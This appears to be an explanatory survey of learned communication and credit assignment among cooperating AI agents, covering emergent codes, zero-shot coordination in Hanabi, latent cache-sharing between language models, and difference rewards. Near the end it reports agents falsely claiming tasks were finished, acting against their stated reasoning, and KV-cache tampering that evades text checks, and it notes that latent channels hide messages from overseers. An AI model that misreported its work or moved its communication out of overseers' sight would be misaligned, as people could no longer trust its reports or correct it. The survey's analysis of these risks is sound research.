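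Neither term specifically rewards a useful code. The scout could score very well on the signalling term by reporting its battery level. The terms are meant to make one agent's behaviour depend on something, so that the other agent has something to learn from.

Eccles and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, each agent sees a handwritten digit and the receiver must name the sum. In the other, one agent can find treasure in a set of tunnels but can't reach it, while its partner can reach the treasure but has to search for it. A treasure run counts as good if it beats all 50 runs without communication. Each figure below is the share of 50 runs that were good.

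| Added terms | Digit sums | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

These are large improvements, but the agents often settled for a poor code. In the typical successful treasure hunt, the finder reported only on the rightmost of four tunnels and left its partner to search the rest. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that they have not completely solved joint exploration. The two terms are also hand-designed, so people still supply part of what makes the code work.

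Agents can also get a high signalling score without communicating. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had pairs of agents exchange messages and then choose actions in simple games with random payoffs. The messages predicted the sender's next action, so the sender appeared to be announcing its moves. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. In the smallest games, the link between messages and moves was about as strong as before, at 0.198 compared with 0.202.

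The agents could not have been using those messages. Each agent's messages were linked to its actions because its network computed both from the same internal layers. When Lowe and colleagues gave the two outputs separate networks, the measure of that link fell to 0.028.

They advise changing the message and checking whether the receiver behaves differently. In their own games, it hardly ever did. The treasure-hunting agents in Eccles and colleagues' experiment did much better on a similar test. When the experimenters fixed the message to the symbol for a particular tunnel, the partner in the typical run reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average instead of 101.

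The agents in Lowe and colleagues' study had only partly shared interests and could see all the payoffs, so they needed messages less than a scout and a driver do. But networks in cooperative teams often share layers in the same way, and the same illusion could arise there.

### A fair race between a designed code and a learned one

When a learned code fails, the cause could be a hard search or simply a channel that is too narrow. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, separate the two by giving a hand-designed sender and a learned one exactly the same channel, with one of four symbols, or 2 bits, per decision. They use three simulated robot tasks. In each, one agent sees a hidden variable with four possible values and its partner has to act on it. The tasks differ in *physical coupling*, the extent to which the agents' bodies affect each other:

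- No coupling: a flying observer sees which of four sectors holds the goal, and a ground vehicle must drive there. This is the scout and the driver with real physics.
- Partial coupling: two robot arms carry a bar to a target that only one of them knows. The simulator hides the bar and the partner's hand from the other arm, which could otherwise follow the bar.
- Rigid coupling: two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, so each can feel where the other is going.

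The table gives the average success rate over 25 training runs with different random seeds.

| Coupling | Unrestricted channel | Designed, 2 bits | Learned, 2 bits | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Partial | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Rigid | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The humanoids have no use for messages, but the observer and the vehicle do. They nearly always learned a code, although agents from different runs could not understand each other's codes. Comparing their results with the silent vehicle's score of zero overstates the benefit of messages, because the silent vehicle had learned to stand still. A vehicle that Chauhan and Bera programmed to pick a sector and drive there succeeded 24.2% of the time.

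With the two arms, the learned sender did only 0.068 better than silence, which is well within the margin of error, and 0.374 worse than the designed sender. The designed sender also had only two bits, so two bits were clearly enough. Individual runs tended either to do well or to stay near the bottom, which the averages don't show, and learning a code moved only a few more runs into the upper group.

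It is less clear why this task is harder to learn than the vehicle task. Chauhan and Bera attribute the difference to coupling, but the tasks also differ in their robots and goals, and the two arms never trained with the bar in view. The task may also be harder because the arms already succeed about half the time without communicating, so a half-formed code can add less. That would fit the point about a driver with a good guess, but the experiment does not test it.

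### Giving the sender a trained listener

A learned sender might fail because its network cannot represent a good code, because training destroys a good code once it appears, or because training never finds one. To tell these apart, Chauhan and Bera started new runs from networks trained with the designed sender. The receiver was already trained to act on a two-bit message, but the sender still had to learn what to send. The average success rate rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 seeds, 16 did better than before, 2 did worse and 7 tied.

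So the channel can carry a good code and the code can persist through further training, which suggests that the difficulty is in discovering one. Some of the improvement may have come from arms that were better at carrying a bar, because the new runs started with the arms' motor skills as well as the listener, and had 15 million training steps on top of an earlier 15 million. Starting from the networks of a silent pair, which have the motor skills but no experience of listening, would help to separate these effects.

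Chauhan and Bera also prove a theorem about what an ideal message encodes when bits are scarce. It depends on what matters to the receiver's choice of action, and on nothing else the sender has seen. In symbols,

$$I(H;M\,|\,\Psi,U) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the sender's history, $M$ the message, $\Psi$ the part of the history that bears on the receiver's decision, and $U$ any randomness the agents share. Once $\Psi$ and $U$ are known, the message reveals nothing more about $H$. For example, if two sectors lie along the same road and the scout can send another symbol at the fork, it has no need to distinguish them yet. In a small problem that Chauhan and Bera solved exactly, a code built to reproduce the state as accurately as possible wasted 47% of what communication could have added. The codes that the flying observer learned are consistent with the theorem, since they carried the goal's sector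 and the direction in which the vehicle had to steer in about equal measure.

The theorem describes the best code but not how a learner could find it, and the choice of learner makes some difference. Chauhan and Bera's main learned channel is a version of DIAL, which passes gradients through the channel. RIAL, which does not, reached 0.691 on the two-arm task, clearly better than silence but 0.245 short of the designed sender. RIAL beat DIAL here, while Foerster and colleagues found the opposite, so passing gradients through the channel does not reliably solve the problem. In a smaller set of 11 runs, Chauhan and Bera tried a critic with access to both agents' information, and the learned sender reached only 0.531.

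All of these learners are variants of PPO, and each ordinary run lasted 15 million steps. A longer run might do better. Chauhan and Bera report that their channel sent the same symbol every time until about 2 million steps, and that one run that looked like a failure at 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million. They report results for the signalling and listening terms only on the observer-and-vehicle task, where the success rate was 0.931. Those terms were designed to help with joint exploration, but they still need to be tested on the two arms, where joint exploration seems to be the problem.

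### An unequal race

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, found even larger gaps between learned and engineered communication. Two agents on a grid had to reach different goals while seeing only the squares near them. On a 10 × 10 grid, agents with a learned channel succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% for agents with an engineered one. On a 15 × 15 grid, the figures were 12.2% and 96.5%.

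But the learned channel carried one bit per step, whereas the engineered one carried eight symbols from an alphabet of eight, or 24 bits. The engineered agents also had a module that simulated their next three steps, and their messages summarised that plan. Training still determined what the symbols meant, so these agents also learned their code, but within a designed structure. The comparison shows that these features together help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of each one.

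In a side experiment, Hill and colleagues gave the learned channel more capacity, and almost every wider version failed to reach even 1% success. Only a single symbol with two or three possible values worked. This suggests that the difficulty was joint exploration rather than a lack of capacity, because a bigger code gives the agents more ways to mismatch. However, the training budget was small, and larger runs might have succeeded.

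Lowe and colleagues' warning also applies to the learned messages. In an easier version of the task, one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% of the time after receiving a 1, which looks like communication. But when Hill and colleagues replaced every message with 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%.

### What does worst-case complexity explain?

Complexity theory might offer a deeper explanation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete even with two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

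The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent sees one square of an enormous grid and must name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has seen. The team loses a point if the two tiles break the rules about which tiles may be neighbours, or if the agents name different tiles for the same square. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they both follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid, and finding one can be extremely hard.

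Free communication makes planning much easier because a team that shares every observation can plan as a single agent would. According to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), the problem then drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but may still take exponential time. If the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, the problem is P-complete and takes only polynomial time.

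When messages are penalized, agents must also choose what to share. Liu, You and Zhang (2026) show in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* that learning to do this is intractable in general, but that for some teams it takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial. Roughly, in these teams an agent affected by a teammate's action also knows what the teammate knew when it acted.

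In both models an agent passes on its actual observations, and its teammates understand them. The agents may have to learn what to share, but they never have to work out what a symbol means.

Worst-case hardness explains less about learned codes than the experiments do. An engineer who needed the best protocol for an arbitrary team would face the same NEXP-complete problem as a learning algorithm, so hardness cannot be the reason a designed sender beats a learned one. Worst-case hardness also concerns the hardest problems of a given size, and choosing a code for the two arms is easy because one symbol per target is enough. Free communication doesn't help a scout and a driver that start out babbling, either. They can send symbols without penalty from the beginning, and the expected gradient is still zero.

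## Why can newcomers and people not read a learned code?

If the scout and the driver do learn a code, it may be useless to anyone else. All 24 perfect codes earn the same reward, so separate training runs settle on different ones by chance. Suppose the driver breaks down and a driver from another run replaces it. The scout sends A for north-west, but the new driver may have learned to read A as south-east.

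Of the 24 codes the new driver could have learned, one agrees with the scout's on all four sectors, six agree on two, eight on one and nine on none. On average, the new pair gets one sector in four right, no better than guessing. With $n$ equally likely messages, the average is $1/n$, so a new pair does worse as the number of messages grows.

A *cross-play* test pairs agents from separate training runs. Chauhan and Bera ran one on their flying observer and ground vehicle, using 600 ordered pairs from 25 training runs. The success rate fell from 98.0% with the training partner to 14.4% with a partner from another run, which is lower than the 24.2% a vehicle achieved by guessing a sector.

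### Different names or different meanings?

Translating one learned code's symbols into another's recovers little of the lost success. If two codes differed only in their choice of symbols, a four-line dictionary would be enough to translate between them. The best kind of dictionary Chauhan and Bera could construct recovered 17.3% of the lost success, raising success to only about 0.29. Even a deliberately scrambled dictionary recovered 8.6%. With 95% confidence, at least 77% of the loss remains with their best dictionary.

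The codes probably differ in what they describe. The observer sends a symbol at every decision, and its symbols carry a mixture of the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle must steer. In one run, A might mostly mean "the goal is in the north-west", and in another, "turn left". A dictionary cannot translate between the two codes because they divide up the situations differently.

A person would struggle to read even one of these codes. Chauhan and Bera fitted a decoder to a single run and used it to predict the goal's sector from each symbol. It was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always predicting the most common sector. On symbols from other runs, it was right 27.1% of the time, or 41.6% after relabelling.

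These results seem to conflict with a theorem in the same paper. Chauhan and Bera prove that, under certain conditions, all the best protocols for a task are the same apart from the names of the symbols:

$$\mathrm{Opt}(R) = \hat{G}\cdot\mu^{*}.$$

$\mathrm{Opt}(R)$ is the set of optimal protocols for a channel of $R$ bits, $\mu^{*}$ is any one of them, and $\hat{G}$ is the set of possible renamings. The names may change with the context, as long as both agents know the context. For example, A and B could swap meanings halfway through a trip.

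The main conditions are that the channel is too narrow for perfect performance, that blurring any distinction in the code lowers the reward, and that no two ways of dividing up the situations are equally good. Ties between divisions are common in tidy problems. If the scout had only three symbols for its four sectors, it would have to use one symbol for two of them, and any of the six possible pairs would work equally well. When Chauhan and Bera solved a small problem exactly, the best code was unique up to renaming the symbols with two symbols and with four, but not with three.

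Their cross-play test could not check the theorem properly. Checking it requires a separate dictionary for each context, and most trips ended before the later contexts arose. The four contexts held about 1,270, 485, 9 and 2 steps on average, so the last two dictionaries were mostly noise. The channel was probably not narrow enough either, because the designed sender succeeded 99.9% of the time with the same two bits. The theorem may well be true but still of little help to an engineer who has to replace a driver.

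### Training agents to expect strangers

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked how separate designers should train agents that must cooperate at their first meeting. The designers can agree on a training method but not on the strategies it produces. This problem is called *zero-shot coordination*.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn the lever's value only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. But two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11, so they would do much better if both pulled the tenth lever.

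Their method, Other-Play, leads agents to that choice. In each training episode it shuffles whatever is interchangeable in the game, separately for each agent, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two agents' policies, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. A strategy that depends on an arbitrary choice among the nine levers does badly under shuffling, whereas the tenth lever always stays put.

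Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colours or numbers. The highest score is 25. In one experiment, agents that trained together scored 23.97 with their partners and 2.52 with strangers. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a stranger took it to mean "play your second card". When training also shuffled the colours, the score with strangers rose to 15.32. The best version, which also learned to predict whether its own cards were playable, reached 22.07.

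Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club. The recruits scored an average of 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with one trained in the ordinary way.

However, Other-Play cannot help the scout and the driver. Their four symbols are interchangeable, so every code is right a quarter of the time after the symbols are shuffled. Unlike a hint in Hanabi, the scout's symbols have no literal meaning that they keep after shuffling.

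One remedy is to use symbols that take different amounts of energy to produce. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) had simulated bodies signal by moving their joints. Some of the ten messages were much more common than others, so a sensible code uses the lowest-energy movements for the most common messages, and separate designers could all arrive at it. The agents had trouble discovering this code. Success with unfamiliar senders reached about 61%, compared with about 34% for always guessing the most common message, but only after the researchers had pretrained the senders to save energy and told the receiver how much energy each movement used. The receiver had also practised on other senders.

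Agents can also learn to agree on a code when they meet. In a game from *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (Cope and Schoots, 2024), a teacher and a student look at three objects in turn while the teacher sends a symbol for each. Only the teacher then sees one of the objects, and it has to tell the student which one. Agents that trained normally memorised a fixed code and ignored the demonstration, so they succeeded with strangers only 39% of the time. When Cope and Schoots shuffled the symbols in every episode, students had to learn from the demonstration, and success with strangers rose to 96%. The game has only three objects and five symbols, and the method needs a period when both agents can see the same things, which the scout and the driver never have.

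Other-Play also needs someone to specify what is interchangeable. That is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but finding such symmetries automatically is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*.

Cross-play between runs of the same software might also be too easy a test, because real designers would write their own software. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 22 versions of Other-Play with different network designs and training settings on Yokai, another cooperative card game. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. In the remaining 11, agents scored 4.85 with strangers from a different version and 4.89 with strangers from the same one. The similar scores are reassuring, but they cover one game and one method, and a single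 team wrote all the versions.

### Strangers, bots and people in 2026

By 2026, agents from separate runs could play Hanabi together almost perfectly. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) also tested how well agents played with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. That bot scores 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself.

| Method | With own partner | With a separate run | With the human-convention bot |
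|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| The same, with a strong bonus for randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| The same, with the conventions supplied in English | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |

A strong bonus for random behaviour discourages arbitrary choices. In Hanabi, it lets agents play almost as well with agents from separate training runs as with their own training partners. But the same agents play very badly with the human-like bot, so agents that can coordinate with each other across runs may still fail with anyone who plays as people do. *Zero-shot coordination* usually means that both sides used the same training method. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) distinguishes it from *ad hoc teamplay*, where the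 methods may differ.

Chirra and colleagues give a language model the rules of the game, tools for running code and two hours to work. In that time, the model writes a playing strategy as a program, tests it by having the program play against itself, and revises it. The program then plays without the model. Each run starts from scratch with a differently worded prompt.

The programs also did well in Overcooked V2, a kitchen game in which some layouts require players to form a convention while they play. On one of these layouts, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 194 with its partner and −30 with a stranger, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218. Programs written by models from different companies also worked together, although weaker models did worse.

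Some of this success may come from what the models read in pretraining. When Chirra and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six standard Overcooked V2 layouts, it could not name any, yet its programs beat every earlier method when paired with strangers. The approach also worked on two new layouts. The explanation is therefore likely to be a shared general sense of what a partner would expect, rather than memorised solutions. People rely on the same sense when they work with strangers.

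These programs are closer to hand-designed protocols than to learned ones, with a language model as the designer. People can inspect them as they can other written rules. Chirra and colleagues read the code and found routines that detect when a partner has departed from a convention and then set up a new one. The evidence still comes from games, where bots that imitate people or follow their conventions take the place of human players. Chirra and colleagues caution that these results do not show that the programs can coordinate safely or effectively with people in real settings.

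### English as a ready-made code

Language models can avoid most of these difficulties by writing to each other in English, which they all know from pretraining. A replacement from another company can join without retraining, and a person can follow the messages. English can also describe new conventions, which is how Claude's Hanabi score with the bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25. According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed multi-agent systems coordinate exclusively through natural language.

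English has drawbacks, though. The sender has to produce its message one token at a time, the receiver has to process every token, and the message may leave out useful information. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives, notes that one token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, whereas the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. But a message can contain many tokens, and most of those numbers may be irrelevant to the receiver's task.

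Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) make a stronger objection in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* Many different internal states can lead to the same sentence, so the receiver cannot recover the sender's state from it, and they argue that the errors build up over a long exchange. They give a mathematical sketch but no experiment. Their argument also assumes that the receiver needs the sender's whole state. Chauhan and Bera's theorem about ideal messages suggests otherwise, because the best message over a narrow channel leaves out whatever doesn't affect the receiver's decision. For example, a driver who only needs to know the sector gains nothing from an exact copy of the scout's state.

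### Sending internal states

*Latent communication* means that language models pass internal numerical states to each other in place of text. Liu describes three main kinds of state:

- An *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input. A sender can mix the embeddings of several possible words, so that the message reflects its uncertainty between them.
- A *hidden state* is the output of one of the model's layers for a particular token. It reflects what the model has worked out from the text so far.
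- A *key-value cache*, or KV cache, stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every attention layer. The model consults it whenever it produces a new token.

At each layer the model compares a query $q$ with all the stored keys $K$ and takes a weighted average of the values $V$:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q^{\top}K}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. A receiver with the sender's cache can consult a document that it has never read.

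Caches are much larger than the text they represent. If a model has 28 layers and stores 512 two-byte numbers per token at each layer, a 1,000-token document produces a cache of about 29 megabytes, although its text takes up only a few kilobytes. Liu points out that sending a state saves time only if the whole process is quicker than writing and reading the text. That process includes setting up the transfer, moving the data, adapting the state to the receiver and inserting it. At 10 megabytes a second, moving this cache would take nearly three seconds. Between two models on the same chip, it could take almost no time.

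### Does training the channel help?

A latent message also lets a training signal pass from receiver to sender, as in DIAL, which used small networks. DiffMAS, the system in *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses this. Several agents take turns adding to a shared KV cache, and the last one writes the answer. Training compares that answer with the correct one and adjusts a small set of added weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the model Qwen3-8B.

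| Test | Single agent | Team using text | Latent team, untrained | Latent team, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 76.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 39.9 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 60.1 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 74.5 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 81.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 83.6 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 |

The gains in the first two rows are large, but AIME has only 30 problems, so 26.7 points is eight problems. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the gain over a single agent on GPQA-Diamond was 4.5 points. The comparison is also uneven. The team using text had no training, so some or all of the improvement could come from practice on similar questions. How much the senders learned is unclear. Yu and colleagues describe the training as end-to-end, but in their diagram of the method, training updates only the last agent, which would mean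 that the receiver learned to read but the senders did not learn to write.

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, made a fairer comparison by training a text team on the same data. In HyLaT an agent sends six internal vectors in place of its explanation and then states its conclusion in words. Three agents, all copies of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, debated questions over two rounds. Averaged over eight sets of questions, the results were:

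| Trained team | Correct answers | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| Vectors with a written conclusion | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |
| Vectors only until the last round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |

The hybrid's latent messages cut token use by 86%, but accuracy fell slightly. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which latent messages also never beat text, though they matched it.

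Text may do worse than a learned code when only the sender has seen the evidence. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a trained cache interface beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models when the receiver lacked the sender's context. A short written summary can easily omit a detail needed to answer a question.

As with small agents, a good score does not prove that the latent message had any effect. Deng and colleagues also cite an audit by Zhang and Emu, who found that agents can appear to communicate while the channel carries little information. A sensible check is to give the receiver a state from a different question and see whether its accuracy falls. *Draft-KV* (2026) mainly studies this dependence on the right cache.

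### Newcomers again

Latent communication brings back the problem of unfamiliar partners, because two caches that look alike may not be interchangeable. Deng and colleagues gave one copy of a small Qwen model a passage and another copy the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered 18% of questions correctly without help and 66.5% when it read the full passage. They then replaced its keys with the most similar ones it had produced on other texts. The replacements were close by the usual measure, with a cosine similarity of 0.826, but accuracy fell to zero. Attention depends on which keys best match a query, and a small shift in the keys can change their ranking.

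Adding the sender's cache alongside the receiver's own worked much better. With a small trained adapter, the receiver did as well as if it had read the passage. But the adapter worked only with senders whose internal states were close to the receiver's, and every attempt to share states between model families failed.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* does report successful transfer from a Mistral model to a Qwen model, using an interface trained to reconstruct the receiver's cache. The two results are compatible if each pair of models needs its own trained translator. Ten different models would then need 90 translators, one for each direction between each pair, and a company that replaced one model would have to retrain 18 of them, compared with none if the models communicated in English. Latent channels also require access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give each other.

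### How much does readable text reveal?

People can read a text message without special tools, and they can check it. If an agent writes "all tests passed", an engineer can look at the test log. A set of vectors contains no statement that anyone can compare with a log. Liu also cites work by Brito and Baquero in which checks on the visible text missed tampering with a KV cache. An error or attack in a latent channel can affect later steps without leaving a readable trace.

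But readable text is not always true. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Cemri and colleagues that agents often say a task is finished when they have not taken the necessary action. Cemri and colleagues also found agents acting against their own stated reasoning. A fluent explanation may therefore not be what drove an agent's next step. This evidence comes from recorded failures, so it does not show how often text is misleading in general.

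A text transcript is unreliable evidence of why an agent sent a message, but it can show overseers what the agent's teammates received. If text is the only channel, the transcript contains everything that passed between the agents, and an engineer can change a message and rerun the team to see what difference it makes.

A hybrid channel is faster but lacks that complete record. Liu recommends binding the visible text to the latent message so that nobody can change one without changing the other, but this cannot guarantee that the two mean the same thing. In HyLaT, a person can read that an agent has chosen answer B, but cannot read the six vectors that may lead its teammates to choose B as well.

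## Why does a team reward not show each agent what it did right?

Even agents that understand each other perfectly have to learn which of their messages and actions helped. They can learn little about this from a team reward, because every agent receives the same number regardless of its own contribution.

With a team reward, if one agent changes its behaviour and the others don't, that agent's reward rises exactly when the team's score rises, so no agent can gain at the team's expense. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system with this property *factored*. As long as the score measures the global objective, the agents learn the right thing, but in a large team they learn it very slowly.

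### How much noise do teammates add?

Suppose that $N$ agents each contribute some amount to the team's score, and that the score is the sum:

$$G = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N.$$

The contributions are independent, and each varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of $s$. One agent has two actions to choose from, and the better one raises its average contribution by $s$. To find out which is better, the agent tries each action $n$ times and compares the team's average scores. The variances of independent quantities add up, so a single score has a variance of $Ns^2$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the agent needs

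$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,N s^2}{s^2} \approx 15.7\,N$$

trials of each action. That is about 16 for an agent working alone and about 1,570 for an agent in a team of 100. The better action adds as much as before, but its effect is now only a tenth of the score's standard deviation.

The 100 agents can all learn from the same 3,140 or so trials, without taking turns, if each picks its actions at random and independently of the others. But real agents adjust their policies as they learn, so the early trials soon stop reflecting how the team behaves.

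Wolpert and colleagues measured the delay in a simulation. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night scored best with six visitors. Agents that learned from the team's score eventually found the best arrangement. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents with a *difference reward* (explained in the section after next). When all seven nights counted equally, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward.

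### Lazy agents

A shared score can also leave an agent doing nothing useful, a problem known as free-riding or the *lazy agent* problem. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two football players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one player becomes the better shot, the team usually does worse when the other shoots instead, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

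The weaker player goes idle because its practice lowers the score, not to save effort as people do when they free-ride, since effort is no burden to these agents. Once idle, it receives full reward whenever its partner scores, and nothing in that reward shows that it could be helping. A language-model subagent that returns an empty report is in the same position if its teammates find the answer anyway. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that shared final rewards can encourage free-riding in such teams.

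An agent can also receive credit for something it did not do. If a cleaning robot happens to turn left just as a teammate in another room empties a bin, the team reward makes the robot more likely to turn left again. Sunehag and colleagues call these *spurious rewards*.

### The difference reward

The difference reward is the team's score minus what the score would have been had this agent taken a default action, such as doing nothing:

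$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions, and $c_i$ is the default. Suppose that the agent switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others act as before. Its difference reward changes by

$$\begin{aligned} D_i' - D_i &= \big[G(a_i',a_{-i}) - G(c_i,a_{-i})\big] - \big[G(a_i,a_{-i}) - G(c_i,a_{-i})\big] \\ &= G(a_i',a_{-i}) - G(a_i,a_{-i}), \end{aligned}$$

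which is exactly the change in the team's score. The default term cancels because the agent's own choice does not affect it. The difference reward is therefore factored, just like the team reward, and this is true for any choice of default.

It is also much less noisy. When the score is a sum, the teammates' contributions cancel and only the agent's own remains. If the default contributes a fixed amount, the agent again needs only about 16 trials of each action, regardless of team size.

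In the bar simulation, a night with $x$ visitors scores $x e^{-x/6}$, and each visitor earns the difference between that score and what it would have been had the visitor stayed at home, which is the default. The sixth visitor raises the score from 2.173 to 2.207 and earns 0.034. A seventh would lower it to 2.180 and earn −0.027. To work out its reward, an agent needs to know only how many others came on its own night. When all seven nights counted, the agents found an odd but nearly ideal solution in which six went on each of six nights and the other 132 all went on the seventh, ruining only that night. In the 2,000th week, a typical group scored 13.05, compared with 6.01 for agents given the team reward.

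### What the difference reward demands

The designer needs a score for the whole team and a reliable estimate of what would have happened without a given agent's contribution. The bar provides both, since its formula is known and one visitor barely affects the others' choices. The estimate is harder to make when agents communicate. Suppose the scout sends A, the driver goes north-west, and the goal is there. If the designer replaces the A with silence but leaves the driver's destination unchanged, the score is still 1 and the scout gets no credit. The message mattered only because the driver reacted to it, so the driver must also be allowed to react to the silence. If it then guessed a sector, it would succeed a quarter of the time, so the scout's fair credit is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

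The noise cancels only if the teammates have the same luck in both versions of events. If the designer reruns a team of 100 from the start and everyone's contribution varies afresh, the rerun's noise adds to the original's. The variance of the difference is then $2Ns^2$, and the agent needs about 3,140 trials of each action, twice as many as with the plain team reward. Averaging over many reruns solves this, but each trial then requires more computation.

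Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that every agent needs its own counterfactual simulation and that a sensible default is often hard to choose. The scout's default, for example, could be silence or a random symbol. The proof holds for either, but the choice changes the size of the credit and may change the noise.

One way to avoid picking a default is to compare the agent's action with the average over all the actions it might have taken. Tumer and Wolpert tested this in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* with 100 agents, each of which decided whether to include its faulty measuring device in a group, with the aim of making the devices' errors cancel out. Agents with the team reward had difficulty learning anything in 200 steps and did worse than a simple search. Agents with the averaged comparison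 did best, and with 1,000 devices their result was about 20 times better than the search's.

### Estimating what would have happened

When nobody can rerun the world, a trained network can estimate the result. COMA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, uses a critic that sees the whole state and every agent's action. It subtracts the average value of the agent's alternatives from the value of what it did:

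$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'|h_i)\, Q(s, a_i', a_{-i}).$$

For example, the scout has seen the goal in the north-west but still picks one of its four symbols at random. The driver reads A as north-west 70% of the time and each of the other symbols as north-west 10% of the time. The average across the four symbols is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25. Subtracting it gives A 0.45 and each other symbol −0.15. Amato explains that the subtraction does not bias the learning, because the average does not depend on which symbol the scout sent.

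In simulated battles from the computer game StarCraft, COMA clearly improved on other methods that use critics. But it relies on accurate estimates from the critic and on a list of every alternative, which is easy to make for four symbols but not for a language model's possible messages. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also consider a full central critic impractical for more than a handful of agents.

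Another approach is to split the team's value into a part for each agent. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, assume that the parts simply add up:

$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Training uses the team reward to correct the sum of the agents' value estimates, which also adjusts each agent's estimate. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own estimate. In two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than training the players separately or as a single agent.

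QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a network that can combine the parts in more complicated ways, on condition that

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

In QMIX, raising one agent's value estimate never lowers the team's, so each agent can still choose its own actions separately. QMIX performed better than both VDN and COMA in StarCraft battles.

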